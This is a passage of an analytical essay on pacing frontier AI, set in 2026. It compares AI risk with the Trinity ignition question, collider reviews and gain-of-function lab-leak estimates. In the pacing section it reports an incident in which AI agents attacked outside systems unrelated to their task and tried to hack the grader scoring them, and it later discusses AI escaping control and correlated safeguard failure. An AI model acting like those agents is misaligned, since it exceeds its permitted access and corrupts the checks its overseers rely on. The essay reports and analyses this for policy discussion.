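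The claim that AI is "coming regardless" also needs evidence, and for American companies the usual evidence is China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing the American labs would slow the Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, so a slowdown would leave them with weaker models to learn from, as well as weaker algorithms to steal. This doesn't show that China would stop, but it undermines the assumption that a rival's progress is independent of the leader's, and a close rival may be dangerous partly because the leader keeps advancing.

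Amodei's case no longer depends on inevitability alone. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. Proof that every country would honour a pause would answer only the claim that it is infeasible. To call a pause undesirable is to claim that the benefits justify the risk. The complaint about consent applies in full to that claim, because the developer is no longer reducing a danger that would exist anyway.

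### Pacing the frontier

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies accepted that somebody should be able to slow AI development. In early June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". Anthropic also warned, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that a slowdown that only let the least cautious catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

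In late July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

Amodei went further in September, just after Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

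Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to speed up once there is a real AGI to study. Amodei now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, so the slowdown still depended on others.

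According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Inspectors cannot solve that problem by themselves, because each side would still want to cheat. But if the heads of the labs would rather stop together than win, as Stuart Russell says they would, they are in an assurance game, in which each will slow down if it is confident that the others are doing so too. Embedded evaluators could then help a great deal by showing each company what the others are doing.

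Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This conflict of interest is a reason for governments to set the limits, which Amodei also wants for the later steps, but it does not show that slower development would be a mistake.

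### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

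One of the organisers' charges, reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The change fits the company's bet, since a lab that thinks pausing alone would give the lead to someone worse has little reason to promise a pause. But the commitments had given outsiders a way to check whether Anthropic would ever stop. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, which leaves the judgement to the company.

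The organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. A company can consistently do both if it is replacing a more dangerous rival, but if it is adding to the race, the money it raises this way increases the danger. The two sides also mean different things by "safe". Anthropic's bet requires it only to be safer than whoever would take its place, and a lab with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could meet that standard without being safe in any ordinary sense.

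The signatures are evidence of distrust in Anthropic but only weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because the signatories agree less about AI than about the company. They include Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.9%, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the questions in the 2023 survey.

Twelve days later, Amodei's second essay addressed the accusation of racing. He described the Race to the Top as setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, and denied that it means rushing to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He also proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the overall pace of development. In September none of the companies had named a model that it would delay, but Anthropic now announced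 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Reports differ on what else it postponed. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, which Amodei said he might extend in January. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the next model. Postponing pretraining delays the next model, whereas a company that postpones a release can keep improving the model internally.

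Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A critic can take the gap as proof that Anthropic will not slow down much on its own, and a defender can reply that a longer wait would only help competitors who have promised nothing. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to expect the delays to cost much. According to Johnson, Amodei meant the pause to nudge other frontier companies into calling for a larger halt. If OpenAI and Google adopted their own waits, that would be much better evidence for the Race to the Top than the promise about evaluators.

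## Checking the physics comparison: the Trinity test and particle colliders

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment to the open letter that frontier lab employees published in July 2026. Zhao wrote that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had thought the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and tested it anyway. Zhao feared that rivalry with China would push AI developers into taking similar risks. The comment implies that the physicists knowingly risked every life on Earth in July 1945, but the documents support only part of that account.

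### Teller's question

According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few leading theoretical physicists at Berkeley in July 1942 to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Edward Teller was already thinking about a second weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the planet.

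Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the problem, while Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked on it. Nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide with enormous energy. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He said Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned.

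### Why the air does not burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics behind it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Fusion can spread through the air only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy in other ways.
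2. To be safe, exaggerate the gain. The report assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they hit each other hard enough, and that every fusion releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles), which is close to the most it could.
3. Then work out the loss. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.
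4. Compare the two at every temperature. The report called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It is very large at lower temperatures and falls to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, but it never reaches 1.
5. Ask whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fast particles would fly out of it before they had passed on their energy.

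The safety factor of 1.6 applies only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in so much air. On the report's figures, heating a ball of that size to 10 MeV would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. The report also estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which raises the shortfall to a factor of about a hundred million. According to Wiescher and Langanke, real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, a temperature at which nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse.

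The report also describes another safeguard. In a larger fireball, escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, so any reaction that started would die out as it spread. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

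### What the physicists knew before the test

The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so nobody could have relied on it when deciding to go ahead with the test. Later accounts have confused the dates. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts Oppenheimer's trip to the lake in July 1943, but Bethe's account ties it to the Berkeley meeting, a year earlier. Wiescher and Langanke write that the government declassified the report in 1979, which must be too late because *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) already cites it and gives its release date as 2 February 1973.

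The conclusion predates the report. Bethe said he reached it in 1942, that Konopinski then did much better calculations at Los Alamos, and that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report on the subject in 1943, which remains unpublished. Before the test, Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

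Bethe's recollections date from decades later, and statements from the 1940s were a little less certain. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make it look safe by comparison. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official history written in 1946 and 1947, attributed the impossibility of ignition to "science and common sense", but it was also written after the test.

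Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and conclude that the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this. The young physicists who took the measurements were not told what they were for. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

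So Zhao's version is wrong on the main point, because the physicists did not go into the test thinking they might burn the atmosphere. They had a strong theoretical argument that it would not happen, based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, though no experiment had yet confirmed it.

### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Horgan's article, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report about AI that gives the same odds.

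Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces what Buck actually wrote. In that passage, Compton says he would not proceed if the chance of vaporising the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". Buck then adds that "calculation proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued.

Three in a million is nine times as high as one in three million. It was also a risk threshold, and Buck said only that the calculated risk was "slightly less". About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that threshold would have meant some 7,000 expected deaths.

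Even the limit is doubtful. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no probability that could have been calculated as just under three in a million. A writer can safely say only that Buck reported this figure as the highest risk Compton would accept.

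Bethe went further in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the air, which either can sustain the reaction or cannot. But anyone in 1945 who could not rule out a mistake in the theory still had to judge how likely one was, and a limit like Compton's would apply to that judgement. According to Bethe, Compton, one of the project's leaders, never saw the calculations. If so, he went on worrying about a question his colleagues had answered.

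By the time Bethe wrote, the evidence was much better. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, had revived Buck's figure in 1975, and the government asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to investigate. Batzel, the laboratory's director, replied that his staff had simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, over seven times the largest bomb ever tested. Even with exaggerated reaction rates, the nitrogen stopped burning after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Batzel also found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as the best fusion fuel known.

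### Colliders and cosmic rays

Batzel also made an argument that did not depend on simulations. Some stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years to burn it, and astronomers have never seen signs of unexpectedly fast burning. Physicists later used the same kind of argument, based on what has already happened in nature, to argue that particle colliders were safe.

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. After members of the public raised fears of a disaster, the laboratory asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review three possible dangers. The collisions might create a black hole. They might shift empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or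 they might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The reviewers ruled out black holes on theoretical grounds. They argued against the change in empty space by pointing to cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Collisions between cosmic rays have already given such a change far more chances to happen than RHIC would. The reviewers used both theory and cosmic rays to argue against strangelets. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than RHIC's collisions, and have not destroyed it.

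The Moon is an imperfect comparison for the collider because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would send any strangelet it made flying off at high speed, and the strangelet might break up as it slowed down. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest and might survive. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets made there would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. The three physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk from RHIC below two in 100 million.

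CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same difficulty with black holes at its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast enough to pass through the Earth, while slower ones made by the collider might stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. Such stars survive for billions of years, so either cosmic rays do not make dangerous black holes or those black holes grow too slowly to matter.

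Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, like the safe draws from Bostrom's urn, because no one would be left to record its destruction. Evidence from other stars also avoids this bias, since people could still observe white dwarfs disappearing.

In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the reviews for treating small bounds on the risk as reassuring in themselves. With six billion people alive, a bound of two in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound in the Brookhaven review, about one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about one in ten billion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous,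 and he accepted that the Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical reasons to rule out a strangelet disaster.

Kent also wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. If Buck's account is right, Compton did set a limit in advance, but he apparently chose it himself, and nobody outside the project could question it.

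### When the argument itself may be wrong

Another difficulty with very small risks is whether to believe them. In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg observed that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a safety review puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second part of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the stated one. Other assumptions give other results:

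| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall risk, when the stated risk is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Lowering the stated risk further would hardly change the last three rows. Checking the argument, or finding a second one that does not share its assumptions, would reduce the overall risk more. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider reviews benefited from this because they drew on both theory and astronomy.

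The formula's weak point is that people have to guess the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and a critic who guesses high enough can make any experiment look reckless. Most mistakes in a safety argument leave its conclusion true. A wrong reaction rate in the 1946 report, for example, could have hidden a real danger only if it was off by a huge factor in the dangerous direction.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, applies the idea to Trinity, using a later mistake by the same laboratory. In 1954 physicists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, because they assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would not contribute. It did, and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord therefore doubts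 that they managed the earlier risk successfully, since that required the chance of a major error to be below 1%. If it was exactly 1%, and an error left a one in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere, the risk was one in 100,000, over three times the limit Buck reported.

Castle Bravo is only a partial match. Its designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while the physicists who studied the atmosphere deliberately overestimated the danger. A threefold error in the size of the Trinity bomb would have been negligible next to a hundred-million-fold shortfall. The more worrying similarity is that the Castle Bravo team had dismissed a reaction that turned out to matter, and the 1946 report acknowledged that the air might burn in a way the physicists had not considered.

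Ord's objection to how the physicists checked their calculations is stronger. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed them, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed one team to argue against proceeding and another to study the problem independently, neither of which required breaking secrecy.

### The Compton constant

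Tegmark has asked AI companies to do something similar to what Compton's colleagues did. He and three MIT students proposed that the companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* quotes news coverage saying that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

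That figure depends on a model's assumptions, which nobody can yet test on a superintelligence. The physicists had the same problem in 1945 because they had not measured the reaction rates. But they could replace each unknown quantity with a value that was almost certainly too pessimistic and still find that the air would not burn. With AI, the estimated chance of disaster ranges from negligible to nearly certain, depending mostly on how pessimistic the assumptions are.

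Publishing a Compton constant could still be useful, because the company would have to state its assumptions about its models and safeguards, and outsiders could then attack the weakest one. But the result would not be comparable to the collider bounds. Suppose a company argues that its new model has a one in a million chance of escaping control, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of escape if it is. The risk is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the company's figure.

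### How far the comparison holds for AI

Teller raised a possibility that most people would have found absurd, and his colleagues took it seriously enough to do the calculations. People who cite Trinity have good reason to demand the same of AI developers. If a single failure could kill everyone, nobody could learn from it, so developers have to make the case for safety before the test. The collider reviews are a better model than Trinity because the laboratories published them and critics such as Kent could respond to them.

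Someone who thinks the alarm about AI is overdone can also cite Trinity, as a case in which experts feared the end of the world until they worked it out properly. But the fear went away because physicists already understood how hot gases gain and lose energy. No comparably reliable theory connects how developers train an AI to what it will do once it is more capable than they are. AI developers also have no natural record comparable to the one for colliders, where white dwarfs have survived billions of years of cosmic ray collisions.

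The popular story also leaves out the tests after Trinity. The first bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, and within a decade the United States was testing hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful. Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear of a chain reaction lasted throughout the testing programme, because larger bombs and underwater tests reduced the estimated margin of safety. This part of the history is closer to frontier AI, where companies release one model after another and a safe release is only limited evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. However, the physicists could apply the same equations to a bomb a thousand times as large, while AI developers have to gather new evidence about each model.

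The Trinity comparison is least helpful for thinking about misuse. The atmosphere did not burn, and three weeks later the United States used the new weapon to destroy Hiroshima. In his letter to Fermi, Teller wrote that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour rather than in physics. Even an accurate Compton constant would likewise cover only the chance that an AI escapes its makers' control, not what people might do with an AI that obeyed them.

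## Checking the biology comparison: pathogen research and laboratory leaks

Unlike the physicists at Trinity, who had no earlier atomic explosions to learn from, microbiologists have handled deadly organisms for well over a century, and some of those organisms have escaped. People who compare frontier AI to pathogen research can therefore point to real accidents, the rules governments wrote in response, and a dispute in which both sides gave numerical estimates of the danger. They usually mean gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to give it a new ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease.

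### Biosafety levels and Asilomar

Laboratories match their precautions to the organism on a scale of four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for germs such as salmonella, which make people ill but rarely kill healthy adults. Level 3 is for germs that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff handle these in ventilated cabinets inside rooms that draw air inwards. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets.

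The rules for splicing genes from one organism into another used a similar scale. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers to suspend certain experiments of this kind. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the estimated risk, that the most dangerous experiments should wait, and that researchers should use weakened bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared disasters did not happen.

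Asilomar is a fair precedent for scientists who want to pause before an accident happens. But recombinant DNA research was a small field funded mostly by public grants, so the NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers.

### What has escaped

In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and became the last person known to die of it. A year later a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread to other people and killed a researcher's mother.

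None of these escapes caused a pandemic. The most likely exception is the influenza of 1977, when a strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared and spread around the world. Some scientists blame a laboratory accident. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier replies in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that nobody knows what happened, and that researchers at the time were testing live strains on people under weak containment. Whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory is also still in dispute. Pathogens do escape from laboratories, but there have been too few large disasters to estimate how often an escape leads to one.

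### The ferret experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it seldom passed from one person to another. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, both laboratories made viruses that spread more easily between mammals. The researchers used ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do.

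When the two groups tried to publish, a US advisory board asked them to wait because the details might help somebody build a weapon. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both groups' papers had appeared in full by the time it ended.

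The main argument for the experiments is that they give early warning. If scientists know which mutations help a virus spread, they can look for them in samples from birds and start making vaccines sooner. American health officials have sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in viruses there.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby doubt that this works, because a mutation can behave differently in another strain. One mutation that scientists regarded as a warning sign turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it deadlier or more contagious. No one has ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began. They also argue that the research should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as better surveillance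 or vaccines, rather than with doing nothing.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Meanwhile, Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

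On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) approved a policy that bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Agencies may fund borderline projects only after an independent body reviews them. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 order's suspension of funding stays in force until the new system is running.

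Anyone who wants governments to treat AI like gain-of-function research should therefore say which year's rules they mean. The present ban would also be a poor model because it covers only federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a similar ban would stop very little of it. The policy also exempts purely computational work in most cases, including software that designs new pathogens.

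### The same accidents, two estimates

Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the 2014 pause and offered a rough calculation of the risk from making contagious, deadly flu viruses:

expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

American laboratories reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In published models, the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. Such a pandemic might infect 24–38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. These inputs imply 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, though Lipsitch and Inglesby reported 2 million to 1.4 billion. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million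 deaths for every year that one laboratory does this research.

Fouchier began with the same accident reports and concluded that an infection from his laboratory would start to spread far less than once in 33 billion years, which is about seven times the age of the Earth. The two estimates of that yearly chance differ by a factor of about 40 million:

| What Fouchier changed | Risk falls by a factor of | Basis |
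|---|---|---|
| Counted only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and counted by worker | 14 | Accident reports, with ten people in his laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | 65% protection in ordinary flu seasons |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% protection |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption drawn from flu studies |
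| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | Assumption |

Together, the assumptions about cabinets, shedding and quarantine account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier admits nobody knows how much the cabinets and training help, but calls a factor of ten conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, call that factor arbitrary. They think vaccines and drugs would cut an infected worker's contagiousness by a factor of five to eight rather than 100, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

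They also find mistakes in the statistics. If there have been no accidents in n years of work, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, not the 1/n that Fouchier used. Many of the workers in the accident reports were already vaccinated or treated, so lowering the risk estimate to account for vaccines and drugs counts their benefit twice.

Their best argument concerns accidents that bypass the safeguards. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent anthrax, Ebola or bird flu samples out of a secure laboratory because they believed the samples were harmless. Airtight cabinets do not help in that case, and nobody quarantines a worker for handling a sample that everyone thinks is dead. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that such a mistake infects somebody, and a 5% chance that the infection starts a pandemic, the yearly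 risk of a pandemic is one in 200,000. That is at least 160,000 times Fouchier's figure, however good the cabinets are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg identified this problem of flawed arguments in safety reviews.

The microbiological risk analyst Lynn Klotz showed how much depends on the later steps. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) accepted a one-in-a-million chance of an infection per laboratory per year, but put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at 10%. If the pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 14 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier (2015) answered that Dutch and American inspectors had approved his procedures, and that many of the objections apply equally to research on natural pathogens.

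Fouchier is right that a national average for ordinary level 3 laboratories is weak evidence about one built for this purpose, and that the altered virus might be less dangerous to people than to ferrets. But the promised early warning works only if ferrets are a good guide to people, so a defender of the research cannot dismiss the ferret results when estimating the risk and also rely on them when estimating the benefit. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015), Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues later found that spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in spread among people across types of flu, which makes ferrets a useful but imperfect guide to both the danger and the benefit.

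### What the dispute means for AI estimates

Among well-known AI researchers, the lowest and highest probabilities of doom are LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9%, which differ by a factor of about 10,000. The flu researchers' estimates differed by far more, even though they had the same record of real accidents to draw on. So if the estimates depend mainly on how well safeguards work when something unexpected happens, more data on AI incidents will not settle the argument.

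Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is especially risky. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, only one action in a million gets past all three. But if a common cause defeats all of them one time in 1,000, the true rate is about one in 1,000, and improving any single safeguard will hardly change it. Readers of such an estimate should look for steps where several safeguards could fail together.

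The flu estimates were still worth publishing because, as with a Compton constant, critics could challenge particular inputs. Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to do the official assessment. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field he was defending, and AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they estimate the risks of their own models.

### AI Safety Levels

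Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as one that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and similar models, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. ASL-2 and ASL-3 both required containment measures, such as protecting the model from theft, and deployment measures, such as blocking dangerous requests.

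Anthropic noted a weakness in the comparison at the time. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems nobody had built, so Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above.

The scheme led Anthropic to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. But the levels proved hard to apply. Explaining its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

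The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used the levels only to describe safeguards already in place. For future models, it called fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Biologists can assign tuberculosis to level 3 because they know what it does to patients. AI developers don't have comparable knowledge of a model they have just trained. Frontier AI is closer to an altered flu virus, whose properties scientists learn only by making and testing it. Regulators have struggled to write rules for those experiments too. The switch from levels to arguments therefore makes sense, but it gives the company more discretion and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rules.

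### The escapes of summer 2026

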